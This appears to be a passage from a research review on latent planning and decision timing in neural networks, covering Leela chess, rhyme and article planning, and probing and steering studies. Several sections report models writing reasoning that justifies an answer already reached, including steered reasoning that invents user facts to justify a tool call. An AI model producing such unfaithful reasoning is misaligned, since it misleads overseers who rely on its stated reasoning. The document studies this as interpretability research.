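*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) found that the chess network Leela often doesn't play the right move even when it has worked it out. The paper uses the logit lens, which shows what the network would play if it stopped after a given layer. This method silences all later layers and passes the activations to the normal output stage. In a tournament between these shortened networks, the version with 12 of the 15 layers was rated 1117, the version with 14 was rated 1670, and the version with all 15 was rated 2268.

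In some puzzles, the correct move was the network's top choice after one of the middle layers but not in its final output. Sandmann and colleagues call these forgotten puzzles. Using the same selection rules as Jenner and colleagues, they collected 8,648 of them, compared with 23,601 solved puzzles. They also required the full network to give more than half its probability to each of the player's later moves once the correct first move had been played. The network could therefore finish these combinations even though it did not choose the first move. Almost half of the combinations ended in checkmate.

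Look-ahead may have failed in these puzzles, and a middle layer may have produced the right move by luck. Luck is a serious possibility because each puzzle gives the shortened networks about 15 chances to be right. Early layers also tend to favour captures, which were the correct move in 77.9 percent of the forgotten puzzles. Alternatively, look-ahead may have worked and a later layer may have overridden the result.

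Sandmann and colleagues therefore repeated the three tests on the forgotten puzzles. The third move's landing square was again unusually important. Cutting the single L12H12 connection again lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10 percent of cases. In one mate-in-two puzzle, it reduced the correct move's probability from 5.8 to 1.0 percent. The probe found the third move with up to 79 percent accuracy, compared with 90 percent in solved puzzles. A probe on a random network also did worse on the forgotten puzzles, so part of this drop probably comes from the positions themselves.

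A further test linked look-ahead to the lost solution more directly. Sandmann and colleagues took the forgotten puzzles in which patching had revealed look-ahead and the correct move still ranked first after the 14th layer. Cutting the L12H12 connection removed the move from first place in 29.9 percent of them. In those puzzles, the move had not ranked first merely by chance because a layer favors captures. In the others, the network may have used different connections or simpler cues.

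In 63.4 percent of forgotten puzzles, the solution survived the last layer's attention step and was lost only in the feed-forward step that follows, where the network processes each square separately. The correct line involved a sacrifice in 87.3 percent of cases, and in 68.3 percent the network chose a quiet move instead. Leela also has a second output that estimates who will win. In 97.0 percent of puzzles, this output rated the position after the correct move higher than the position after the move the network chose.

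### A learned preference for safety

Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the last layers favour safe moves because these are usually better in ordinary games. They checked this by measuring how much each layer's preferred moves would change features of the position such as the safety of the player's king. For a feature *c*, the score of layer ℓ is

$$\Delta c_\ell = \sum_{m} \pi_\ell(m)\,\bigl[c(s'_m) - c(s)\bigr]$$

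where $\pi_\ell(m)$ is the probability that the layer gives to move *m*, and $s'_m$ is the position after that move. Suppose a layer gives 70 percent to a move that improves king safety by 10 points and 30 percent to one that reduces it by 20. Its score is 7 − 6 = 1. Early and middle layers favoured attack, while the late layers increasingly favoured protecting the king and reducing the opponent's threats.

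They then steered the activations after the 14th layer so that the network gave less weight to reducing the opponent's threats. At the best steering strength, the solve rate on a general set of 10,000 puzzles rose from 88.6 to 92.4 percent. The network solved 519 puzzles it had previously failed, but failed 129 it had previously solved. In the separate set of 8,648 forgotten puzzles, it recovered 71.7 percent. Steering in random directions had much smaller effects.

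The 71.7 percent figure calls for caution because the same steering also helped with puzzles that no layer had solved before. In the general set, it recovered 62.4 percent of the forgotten puzzles and solved 34.4 percent of those the network had never solved at any layer. These percentages imply that about 280 of the 519 new solutions were to forgotten puzzles and about 240 were not. Steering therefore did more than release solutions that the last layer had blocked. It also made the network play more boldly, which is often right in puzzles. The higher success rate on forgotten puzzles supports the override explanation, but the network may also have already been closer to solving them. Sandmann and colleagues do not know how the network implements the preference, and they ran their causal tests on only one version of Leela.

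The training objective did not cause the errors on the forgotten puzzles. Leela's network learns to match how often the search program visits each move. When Sandmann and colleagues ran that search on these puzzles, an average of 93.1 percent of the visits went to the correct move. The 14th layer's choices were closer to this target than the final output in 77.5 percent of cases. The training data probably never included these positions, so the network applied a preference that works well in others.

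The late preference for safety replaces a leading aggressive move with a safer one. This isn't deferral, because the network always has to move, though it may look like the charioteer holding back the horses. Removing the last layer also harms the network's other skills, lowering its rating by about 600 points. The result still matters for deferral because cached waiting and a learned plan can coexist in one forward pass, and the waiting may override the plan. An agent could work out that it should act now and still wait because training gave it a general preference for caution. Someone who read the plan from its activations would then predict the wrong behaviour.

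### A noun that chooses its article

A language model also uses one forward pass for each token, so it could plan within a pass before it writes any reasoning. Hanna and Ameisen set two conditions for calling this latent planning. A representation must cause the model to produce a particular word or idea later (forward planning), and the same representation must shape the words in between so that they fit that word or idea (backward planning).

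They illustrate the second condition with the sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin". A model may already represent Austin when it reads "Texas", and that representation may later cause it to write "Austin". But the model would write "is" whatever the capital was, so the representation does not affect the words leading up to "Austin".

The choice between "a" and "an" provides a better test. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to write the article before it names the profession. The correct article is "an" because the next word will be "accountant". To study how models make this choice, Hanna and Ameisen used transcoders, auxiliary networks that represent a layer's activity as many features, only a few of which are active at once. In the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen-3, features for "accountant" were active at the word "is" and activated other features that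 make "an" more likely.

Hanna and Ameisen tested five Qwen-3 models, with between 0.6 and 14 billion parameters. All five wrote "a" in more than 80 percent of the cases that called for it. However, the two smallest always wrote "a", which is correct for 353 of the 458 professions and objects in the data, or 77 percent. The models with 4 and 8 billion parameters wrote "an" correctly more often, but only the largest model did so in more than 80 percent of cases.

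Setting the planning features to zero made the models less likely to write a correct "an". Where a model had failed to write "an", multiplying these features by five made it much more likely to do so, even in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models. Multiplying random features didn't help. Neither change to the planning features had much effect where "a" was correct. The models seem to write "a" by default, without a plan, but need to use the coming noun to write "an".

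The "accountant" feature pushes the output towards "an" mostly through features for the article. When Hanna and Ameisen froze all the other features, so that it could act only directly, its effects became much weaker. To address the objection that the model treats "an accountant" as a single unit, they use the prompt "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", which should continue with "is 1". A verb and a number are less likely to form a single stored phrase. Some smaller models calculated the number correctly but wrote "there are 1 dog".

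These examples meet both conditions, but the plans extend only one word beyond the current choice. They are closer to Leela, where a future move affects the present one, than to a long sequence of planned actions.

### Rhymes that models plan or improvise

Rhyming couplets allow longer plans, because a model can choose the last word of a line before writing the rest. After a first line ending in "grab it", Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* recounts that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the model began the second line. When researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the line ended in "a powerful habit" instead.

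Hanna and Ameisen looked for the same ability in Qwen-3. At the end of the first line, they suppressed the features for its rhyme sound and strengthened those for another. The largest model showed forward planning by producing the new rhyme in about 40 percent of cases, compared with a normal rhyming rate of about 60 percent. To test for backward planning, they removed the last word of the steered line and had the model complete it again, still steering towards the new rhyme. A line built to suit that rhyme should have helped, but the model did no better than with the original line. It apparently kept track of the sound and found a suitable word near the end. In a small minority of couplets, larger models seemed to plan a short phrase, such as "in the night", around its last word.

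*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* applies a stricter test to individual features. A feature must favour a particular future word, and suppressing it must change the next word, change something in between and remove the future word. On the "grab it" couplet, Gemma-2-2B wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", but none of its features passed. Those that favoured "habit" affected the output only at the last word, so the model had improvised the rhyme. Both models' rhymes were acceptable, and a reader could not have told from them which model had planned.

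The same small model did plan in some programming tasks. In one, it had to form the largest possible number from a list of digits. Just before it wrote the variable name "digits", a feature for "sort" was active. Suppressing the feature made the model start a different program, which failed its tests. The version of Gemma without instruction tuning also planned, but succeeded less often on tasks that involved planning. This suggests that instruction tuning improved an existing ability to plan.

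Other examples are less convincing. For a formula that ends in (*n* + 2), the test traces the plan for "2" to a feature in the first layer, at the word "find" in the prompt. The network has done very little processing by that layer, so suppressing the feature may have disturbed its reading of the task without removing any plan for the formula.

### Plans that a probe can read but the model doesn't use

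In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) compared readable and active plans in 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families. They used probes to predict the final word of a couplet from the activations at the line break, before the model wrote the second line. In the largest model of each family, the probe predicted the word clearly better from the line break than from the next token. By that measure, all three models seemed to have prepared a rhyme.

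Ma and Rui then took activations from a prompt with a different rhyme and inserted them at the last word of the first line or at the line break. The table gives the percentage of second lines that used the other prompt's rhyme when Ma and Rui replaced the activations in all layers, for the smallest and largest models in each family and one other.

| Model | Last word (%) | Line break (%) |
|---|---|---|
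| Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 1 | 7 |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | 76 | 1 |
| Gemma-3, 1 billion | 37 | 1 |
| Gemma-3, 12 billion | 90 | 0 |
| Gemma-3, 27 billion | 85 | 67 |
| Llama-3, 1 billion | 59 | 2 |
| Llama-3, 70 billion | 75 | 2 |

Only the largest Gemma used what it stored at the line break. No other model, including the seven left out of the table, exceeded 7 percent there. The others took the rhyme from the last word of the first line, even when a probe could read the answer at the line break. Size doesn't explain the difference, since the largest Llama has more than twice as many parameters as the largest Gemma.

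In that Gemma model, Ma and Rui traced the transfer to five attention heads that copy rhyme information from the last word to the line break. Replacing what these heads carry changed the rhyme in 57 percent of cases, close to the 63 percent from replacing all the activations at the line break in the best single layer. But they used only five pairs of prompts, and the rate for the full replacement ranged from 40 to 90 percent between pairs. They also measured only whether the rhyme changed, not whether the earlier words prepared for it. The result shows that Gemma stores and uses information about its rhyme, but Hanna and Ameisen require more than that for planning.

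A negative result at the line break doesn't rule out planning either. A model could compute a planned rhyme at the last word of the first line and store it there. Replacing the activations at that word changes both the representation of the word and any plan stored with it, so the test can't separate their effects.

### Fast deliberation and slow habit

These results undermine the usual assumption that fast responses are reflexive and slow ones are deliberate. Leela looks ahead within one forward pass, and Qwen-3 does too when it chooses an article to fit a noun it hasn't written yet. Gemma-2-2B can write a whole line, over many forward passes, without planning its ending.

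Time still affects how much an agent can work out. Leela's look-ahead fades by the seventh move, perhaps because the network has only 15 layers. The full engine also solves the forgotten puzzles with enough search, but it needs more when it starts from the final layer's preferences than from the 14th layer's. Longer search can therefore correct a cached preference that had overridden the network's first calculation.

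Outcome waiting, by contrast, may need no thinking delay. In a single pass, a network could compare the two rewards in the marshmallow task and choose to wait. To find out whether a network does this, an experimenter would have to edit its representation of the later reward and see whether it still waits.

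## Whether language models decide before or during their reasoning

A single forward pass can already contain a plan, so a language model might settle on its action while it reads the prompt and then write reasoning that leads to that action. It would appear to deliberate even though it had already decided. To test this, researchers train a probe to predict the eventual action from the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model writes any reasoning. They repeat the prediction at later points in the text, then steer the activations along the direction the probe found to see whether the action changes.

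Three studies from 2026 used all or part of this test, and their results conflict. They mostly report a probe's success as an AUROC, the chance that the probe scores a random case where the model acted higher than a random case where it didn't. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

### Tool calls that a probe can predict

*Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) studies whether a model calls a software tool or replies without one. It tests two models trained to reason before they answer, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, on two sets of requests, When2Call and BFCL. For many of these requests, the model should not call a tool, because information is missing or no available tool fits.

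Before any reasoning, the probe's AUROC was above 0.95 in three of the four combinations of model and benchmark, and above 0.90 in the fourth. It dropped when the reasoning was about 5 percent complete, then rose to nearly 1 by the end. The decision read at the start matched the one read at the end more than 80 percent of the time.

To steer the models, they averaged the activations from cases with a tool call and subtracted the average from cases without one:

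$$v = \mu_{\text{tool}} - \mu_{\text{no tool}}, \qquad h' = h + \alpha v$$

A positive α pushes the model towards a call and a negative α pushes it away from one. The table gives the percentage of decisions that changed at the strongest setting, out of 100 test cases in each direction.

| Model and benchmark | Call removed, with reasoning | Call removed, without | Call added, with reasoning | Call added, without |
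|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49 | 18 | 62 | 29 |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26 | 20 | 53 | 27 |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11 | not available | 21 | not available |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58 | not available | 79 | not available |

The paper's summary gives a range of 7 to 79 percent. A direction taken from an unrelated true-or-false task changed no decisions, so the effect doesn't come from just any disturbance.

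The reasoning often changed to fit the new decision. In one case, the user wrote "play baby Shark", and the only tool available set the volume. Without steering, Qwen3-4B responded that it couldn't play the song. With steering, it wrote that the request was about music and not about volume, but then treated the volume tool as a way to play the song and set the volume to 100.

Two other language models sorted the steered responses into six categories. For Qwen3-4B on When2Call, they agreed on 58 cases where steering had added a call. In 53 of these the reasoning invented facts, values or wishes of the user, and in the other 5 it mentioned an obstacle and dismissed it. When steering instead removed a call, the most common result was longer reasoning full of hedges, or reasoning that wavered between the options.

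I-would-have-called-it-anyway explanations like these are what one would expect if the decision came first, but the task partly forces them.

If a tool call requires a value that is missing, a model can't make the call without inventing the value. Almost any added call in such a case will therefore come with invented support, whether the model decided before or during its reasoning. The judging models also had information about which response was steered and in which direction.

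A larger problem is that Esakkiraja and colleagues added the steering direction throughout the reasoning as well as at the prompt, so their results show that the direction affects the decision, but not that the decision was complete before the reasoning began. Steering Qwen3-4B also worked better with reasoning than without it, which suggests that part of the effect came through the reasoning text. On When2Call, the cases where steering added a tool call had originally taken about 420 tokens of reasoning, compared with 158 where it failed to add one, so steering seems to have overturned mainly the less obvious decisions.

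### Answers that come before the explanation

*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) tested five models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families. The models were trained to follow instructions but had no special training in long reasoning. Each answered four kinds of yes-or-no questions after the words "Let's think step by step:", and the probe read the activations at the colon.

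Cox and colleagues also changed the reasoning directly, replacing it with either an ellipsis or an edited version that implied the opposite answer without stating it. The results for Gemma 2 9B depended heavily on the task.

| Task | Accuracy without and with reasoning (%) | Probe AUROC | Answers changed by ellipsis (%) | Answers changed by misleading reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 87.4, 87.8 | 0.999 | 2 | 70 |
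| Logical deduction | 65.4, 89.6 | 0.878 | 20 | 38 |
| Judging social behaviour | 89.8, 88.6 | 0.996 | 0 | 18 |
| Plausibility of sports statements | 77.8, 89.0 | 0.956 | 52 | 54 |

The probe did worst on logical deduction, where reasoning improved accuracy most. In the other four models, its AUROC on that task was between 0.69 and 0.78. The probe could predict the answer almost perfectly in advance on tasks the model could answer well immediately, such as anachronisms.

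But later reasoning could still change a model's early answer. Misleading reasoning changed 52 to 78 percent of the answers about anachronisms, depending on the model, even though the probe's AUROC on that task was at least 0.988.

Steering along the probe's direction changed more answers than steering in random directions at right angles to it. After steering, the reasoning sometimes included a false premise, such as Lionel Messi being a basketball player. In other cases the reasoning stayed correct, but the answer did not follow from it. For example, one model wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit and then rejected the statement that they were.

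Cox and colleagues take such mismatches as evidence that the answer can bypass the written reasoning. They concede that their steering also acted on the tokens of the answer itself, which could produce the same mismatch. Strong steering also often broke the reasoning. Of a random sample of 200 steered responses that they reclassified, 108 had originally been judged to contain both a false premise and a conclusion that didn't follow.

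Cox and colleagues repeated the experiments on GPT-OSS 20B, a model trained to reason at length. The probe scored above 0.9 on anachronisms, but on the other tasks it scored considerably lower than it had in the other models. Even for anachronisms, steering changed barely more answers than random directions did. They suggest that such models may do more of their deciding during reasoning.

That may be right, but the steering result only weakly supports it. GPT-OSS 20B is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parts. Esakkiraja and colleagues left it out of their own steering experiments because they thought this design needed a different technique. They did probe it, and found that its tool calls were strongly predictable before it began to reason.

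### Speaking or staying silent

Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, studied the choice closest to abstention. A model reads part of a group conversation and decides whether to speak now, for instance to correct a mistake or supply a missing figure, or to stay silent. It should speak at only about 13 percent of the decision points in the data. The main model, Qwen3-8B, can run with or without reasoning on the same weights, so comparing the two modes doesn't require a second model.

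The main score is macro-F1, the average of two F1 scores, one for speaking and one for silence. For speaking,

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

where *TP* counts correct interventions, *FP* unnecessary ones and *FN* missed ones. The published error rates fit a test set with 38 real opportunities to speak and 362 moments for silence, which gives the counts below. The last row applies the same formula to a policy that never speaks.

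| Policy | Spoke when it should (of 38) | Spoke when it shouldn't (of 362) | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B without reasoning | 37 | 358 | 0.096 |
| Qwen3-8B with reasoning | 16 | 84 | 0.536 |
| Direct classifier | 35 | 100 | 0.620 |
| Never speaks | 0 | 0 | 0.475 |

Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B spoke almost every time. With reasoning, it spoke much less often, but it missed 22 of the 38 moments that called for speech and scored only slightly better than it would have by never speaking. Its responses still distinguished the cases somewhat, since it spoke in 42 percent of the moments that called for it and 23 percent of those that didn't. Qwen3-30B and Nemotron-3-Nano also scored very low without reasoning and much higher with it.

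The direct classifier is Qwen3-8B trained further to output its decision immediately, without writing any reasoning. It stayed silent in 262 of the 362 moments when it should have. So a language model can learn to hold back selectively without written deliberation, although the original Qwen3-8B needed its reasoning mode to hold back at all. When Mendi and Bent switched on reasoning in the classifier, its score fell to 0.367.

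They then probed the reasoning policy's activations for its decision at several points. At the end of the prompt, the probe had an AUROC of 0.664. A simple classifier that used only the words of the prompt reached 0.631, so the activations added little. The probe's AUROC stayed between 0.64 and 0.68 at a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way through the reasoning, and reached 0.976 at the end of the reasoning. For the direct classifier, the probe's AUROC was 0.997 at the end of the prompt.

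Probes could detect what the conversation needed earlier than whether the model would speak. Before the reasoning, a probe picked the right kind of intervention out of five with a balanced accuracy of 0.506, compared with 0.20 for guessing. By the end of the reasoning, this had fallen to 0.335. Mendi and Bent conclude that the model recognises the situation first and works out what to do about it while it reasons.

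This reading is plausible, but the contrast between 0.997 and 0.664 is weaker evidence for it than it seems, because any model must represent its output just before producing it. The direct classifier outputs its decision in the first token after the prompt, as it was trained to do. The reasoning policy reaches the equivalent position only when its reasoning ends, and its decision is almost as readable there.

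### What can mislead such a test

Mendi and Bent describe several ways to get a false result, and some of them bear on the other two studies.

When positive cases are rare, a useless probe can have high accuracy. If a model should speak 13 percent of the time and does, a probe that always predicts silence is right 87 percent of the time. AUROC avoids this problem because a probe that gives every case the same score gets 0.5. This problem hardly affects the other studies, which also report AUROC. About 57 percent of When2Call cases require a tool, so the two outcomes are fairly balanced.

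Clues in the text are a more serious problem. In Mendi and Bent's data, many of the moments for silence came from ordinary conversation, while the opportunities to speak came from specially built scenarios, so a probe could learn to recognise the source. When they controlled for this by comparing cases within each kind of intervention, the early signal fell close to the level that the words alone could predict. When they used complete conversations instead of short extracts, a modest early signal remained.

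Neither of the other papers reports such a text-only comparison for its probes. Esakkiraja and colleagues built their BFCL test by combining a set of requests that no tool fits with a set of simple requests that have a suitable tool, and some When2Call prompts offer no tools. A probe could score well by detecting which set a request came from or whether the prompt offers tools. Pairs of tasks that differ in a single element, like those of Liu and colleagues, would make this much harder.

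An early probe might also detect the need for a tool, which is distinct from a decision to use it. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) reports that probes could detect this need before generation in six models, with AUROCs from 0.89 to 0.96, even when the model failed to act on it. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) reports training one probe for the need and another for the action. The informative cases are those where the model needs a tool but doesn't call it, or calls one it doesn't need.

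A probe placed late in the reasoning can pick up what the model has already written. Mendi and Bent raise this concern about the reasons a model states, because their probe matched the stated reason more often than the correct one at the end of the reasoning but not before it. The concern also applies to their figure of 0.976. If the reasoning ends with a sentence such as "I should stay silent", the probe could predict the decision from that sentence alone. Their text-only classifier can't rule this out because it was given the prompt but not the reasoning. The early readings in the other two studies don't have this problem because they were taken before any reasoning existed.

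Finally, removing reasoning can change how the model operates as well as the information it has, so a changed decision may not show that the model depended on the missing content. When Mendi and Bent cut the reasoning off halfway, 27.7 percent of decisions changed, compared with 40.3 percent when they replaced the reasoning with neutral filler of the same length. Nearly all the changes with filler were towards speaking, which is what Qwen3-8B does without reasoning. They use the difference, 12.6 percentage points, to estimate the effect of the content. Even this may be too high, since the remaining reasoning might keep the model in its reasoning mode better than filler does.

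The ellipsis test has a similar weakness. Gemma 2 9B judged 77.8 percent of the sports statements correctly when asked for an immediate answer. Losing its reasoning should therefore have changed at most about a quarter of its correct answers, yet the ellipsis changed 52 percent. The odd format must have caused some of those changes. But it can't explain the low rates of change on the other tasks, because a disruption would tend to raise those rates.

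### Why the studies disagree

Differences between tasks probably explain most of the disagreement. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) found both patterns within the same models. They tested DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B on two sets of multiple-choice questions, one mostly on factual recall and the other on graduate-level science. They compared a probe with another language model that read the reasoning so far and named the answer it pointed to.

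On the factual questions, the probe could predict the answer almost from the start, long before the reader could. On the science questions, the probe and the reader both began near chance and improved together. In DeepSeek-R1, their rates of improvement differed by an average of 0.417 on the factual questions and 0.012 on the science questions. For GPT-OSS 120B, the figures were 0.435 and 0.227. Larger models also reached their answers earlier on the factual questions, so a question that is hard for one model can require only recall from another.

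This fits the differences within the three studies. Cox and colleagues got their weakest early readings on logical deduction, and GPT-OSS 20B had readable tool calls but mostly unreadable yes-or-no answers. It is often plain from the prompt whether a request matches a tool, but less plain whether to interrupt a conversation. Every policy scored low on the interruption task, which suggests that it was difficult.

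The same model can also decide either before or during its reasoning. Jo (2026), in *Committed Before Reasoning*, asked Qwen3-8B whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The correct answer is to drive, because the car has to be there, but the model recommended walking in 194 of 210 responses. Reasoning barely helped, though 9 of the 10 correct answers included it. Jo then used a second language model, trained to answer questions about another model's activations, to examine Qwen3-8B's activations just before the recommendation. The second model output "walk" for 10 of 16 responses that recommended walking and 5 of 6 that recommended driving.

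Jo suggests that the model leans towards walking by default and that reasoning occasionally overrides this. The sample is tiny, and a reading of "walk" just before the model writes "drive" could equally be wrong. The behaviour alone shows that reasoning doesn't guarantee a new decision, even in the model that seemed to decide late about speaking.

The results also depend on the kind of probe. Boppana and colleagues report that ordinary linear probes, which read one token at a time, did little better than chance throughout the reasoning, but probes that combined information from many tokens succeeded. Mendi and Bent used single-token probes, so their flat scores up to three-quarters of the way through may mean only that the decision wasn't stored at the tokens they sampled. The early dip that Esakkiraja and colleagues found could have the same cause, rather than being a sign of renewed doubt.

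In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B move through a small grid to fetch a key and reach a goal. They interrupted its reasoning at many points and made it choose a move immediately. The probability of the move it eventually made averaged 0.35 over the first tenth of the reasoning and 0.92 over the last quarter. Its preferred move changed six times on average before it settled, typically about halfway through the reasoning.

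In the 753 decisions where the text contained an explicit commitment, the model's preference had almost always settled before that commitment, by a median of 523 tokens. The second half of the reasoning may have added nothing. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) reports a similar pattern for the same model on mathematics problems. The model showed real uncertainty up to a certain point, and its reasoning after that appeared to have little influence on the answer. One piece of reasoning can therefore form a decision and then justify it, so "before or during" is too simple a choice.

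Differences in training are harder to assess. The models that Esakkiraja and colleagues used were trained to reason and still showed strong early signals of their decisions, so such training doesn't by itself make a model decide during its written reasoning. Better controls would probably lower some of the early scores, but nobody has measured by how much.

### What would show that the reasoning formed the decision

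A simple way to test whether a model decides before it reasons is to run the same prompt many times. The activations at the end of the prompt are the same in every run, but the reasoning differs because the model picks its words partly at random. If the decision also differs, the prompt alone can't have fixed it. The test also requires confirming that the final choice isn't itself random. In *Why2Speak* it wasn't, since the model gave its decision a probability near 1 once the reasoning was over.

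Mendi and Bent's training runs suggest that the prompt often came close to determining the decision, even though the probe could barely detect the decision there. In their first runs with reinforcement learning, all eight responses to a prompt earned the same reward for about 15 prompts in 16, which means that they contained the same decision. With more random sampling and sixteen responses per prompt, this fell to about 3 in 16. Either the decision was already present in a form the probe missed, or the reasoning reliably reached the same result, just as adding the same numbers again gives the same sum.

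Swapping the reasoning tests more directly whether it influences the decision. Okcu and colleagues transplanted partial reasoning from one decision into another. When the model was then forced to choose, its choice followed the transplanted text. Editing the model's activations had much less effect. *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026) reports a similar swap in a model that navigates from images, with the images, instructions and weights kept fixed. The model's decisions followed the new text, even when that text was a plausible argument with only the direction of its conclusion reversed.

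A model could pass that last version by copying the conclusion. The misleading reasoning that Cox and colleagues used is a better test because it implied an answer without stating it. Of the three studies, theirs gives the clearest evidence that a model can draw its answer from reasoning it is given. It doesn't show that a model draws its answer from its own reasoning, which it may have written to suit an answer it already had.

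To separate these possibilities, an experimenter could combine swapping with steering. The first test would give the model the steered reasoning about "baby Shark", without its conclusion and with steering switched off. If the model now sets the volume, steering affected the decision through the text. The second test would steer only the last token of the prompt and supply the original, unsteered reasoning, again without its conclusion. If the model does not call the tool, the early state affects the decision only through the text the model would have written. If decisions also vary between runs of the same prompt, these two results would show that the reasoning formed the decision. None of the three studies reports this combination.

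## The search for a separate component inside language models

What keeps a model reasoning until it decides is a separate question from when it decides. One part of the model could be delaying the answer, or the same weights could just be producing one reasoning token after another. To count as a distinct controller, a component must have a specific location and control deferral in several tasks, and removing it must leave the model's other skills intact. Research on language models suggests three candidates: a learned switch between kinds of reasoning step, a shared internal format for unspoken concepts, and a direction in the activations that shifts choices between sooner and later rewards.

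### Knowing when to reason

In the Countdown experiments, reinforcement learning strengthened habits such as checking and backtracking once a model had them. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2026) proposes and tests the more specific idea that a base model, which has only learned to predict text, can already carry out the steps of good reasoning. On this view, a reasoning model trained from it mainly learns when to use each step, and this learned timing could be a gate.

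The researchers first sorted sentences from the reasoning model's solutions into kinds of step. They used a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that describes activations as a few active features, and limited it to between 5 and 15 features per model. They then ran the base and reasoning models on the same text and marked where the models' most likely next tokens differed. For each kind of step, they trained a steering direction that made the base model more likely to write the reasoning model's token at those places.

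The resulting hybrid writes with the base model but consults the reasoning model at every token. If the two agree on the next token, the hybrid writes it. If they disagree, the autoencoder reads the reasoning model's activations and picks a kind of step, and the matching direction steers the base model's choice of token. A small extra network sets the strength of the steering. The main measure is the share of the accuracy gap that the hybrid closes:

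$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{hybrid} - \text{base}}{\text{reasoning} - \text{base}}$$

For example, the base model Qwen2.5-32B solved 61.1 percent of the problems in the mathematics benchmark MATH500, and a reasoning model trained from it solved 95.8 percent. The hybrid solved 81.8 percent, recovering about 60 percent of the gap.

| Reasoning model | Training | GSM8K (%) | MATH500 (%) | Hendrycks-MATH (%) |
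|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORZ-0.5B | Reinforcement | 83.0 | 95.3 | 107.4 |
| ORZ-1.5B | Reinforcement | 71.3 | 82.7 | 88.3 |
| ORZ-7B | Reinforcement | 87.8 | 49.7 | 49.1 |
| ORZ-32B | Reinforcement | 93.6 | 59.8 | 49.2 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | Distillation | −3.0 | 5.7 | −8.5 |
| R1-Distill-8B | Distillation | −3.4 | 1.2 | −5.5 |
| R1-Distill-14B | Distillation | 22.2 | 18.3 | 15.4 |
| R1-Distill-32B | Distillation | 31.8 | 14.8 | 12.5 |
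| QwQ-32B | Both | 29.1 | 14.3 | 16.3 |

Recovery averaged 76 percent for the models trained by reinforcement learning. For distilled models, which learn by imitating solutions that DeepSeek-R1 wrote, the paper gives an average of 11 percent. The table's twelve figures for distilled models average 8.5 percent, but adding QwQ-32B raises this to 10.7 percent, so the published average probably includes it.

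ORZ-32B and R1-Distill-32B make the most informative comparison because they share a base model and the hybrid had similar gaps to close on MATH500 (34.7 and 36.5 points). The hybrid gained 20.7 points with ORZ-32B while steering 12 percent of tokens, but only 5.4 points with R1-Distill-32B while steering 23 percent. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use steps it can already perform, while distillation changes the steps themselves. They concede that their training method may instead have failed to find good directions for the distilled models.

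They also tested ORZ-1.5B and ORZ-32B with parts of the method removed. The full hybrid recovered about 77 percent of the gap on GSM8K and MATH500. Choosing the kind of step at random reduced recovery to 20–28 percent. Replacing the directions with random ones of the same length made the hybrid worse than the base model. Steering at random positions reduced recovery to −8 percent for ORZ-1.5B and 28 percent for ORZ-32B, so timing matters.

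However, the method takes the timing from a complete reasoning model and doesn't find the part of that model that produces it. The two models may also disagree for reasons other than the need for a new kind of step. If the base model is about to write a wrong digit, the reasoning model will probably disagree, and steering at that moment may help by making the mistake less likely. Venhoff and colleagues reply that a few directions, applied to so few tokens, carry too little information to specify an answer.

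That argument is weaker than it looks, because steering can carry much more information than an answer requires. Each choice among 15 directions can carry up to 3.9 bits, so steering 5 percent of a 500-token solution could carry almost 100 bits, while a three-digit answer needs only about 10. The directions represent broad kinds of step, so they are unlikely to encode digits, but they could still steer the base model away from errors. A switch that read only the base model's activations would avoid this problem, since its timing would not depend on a better model's view of each token, but it would need to recover as much of the gap.

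### More backtracking and better backtracking

A direction inside the reasoning model itself can also control a kind of reasoning step. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues had already tested this in three distilled models in *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025). Another language model labelled the parts of 500 reasoning texts where the models backtracked, expressed uncertainty or tried out examples. For each behaviour, the researchers subtracted the average activations over all texts from the average where the behaviour occurred. They chose the layer where adding the result would most affect the next token.

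On 50 new tasks, adding a direction made its behaviour more common, and subtracting it made the behaviour rarer. In the Llama-based model, layer 12 worked best for every behaviour tested, but most of the behaviours had distinct directions, so the shared layer is not evidence for a single mechanism that holds back answers. The experiment measured how much of the text showed each behaviour, and a model can backtrack more often without doing so at better moments.

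Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026), in *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, examined whether the behaviours that training makes more common are associated with correct answers. They had GPT-4o label the behaviours in 15,282 reasoning texts from 15 models. They calculated each behaviour's "lift", the accuracy of texts that contain it minus the accuracy of texts that don't.

Self-correction appeared in about 21 to 55 percent of responses from reasoning models, depending on the benchmark, and in 3 to 15 percent of responses from comparison models. Reasoning models also expressed uncertainty and tested hypotheses much more often. In text-only models, the lift was 12.4 points for self-correction, 1.0 for hypothesis testing, and −13.9 for uncertainty. Well-calibrated confidence had a lift of 79.6 points but was about equally common with and without reasoning training.

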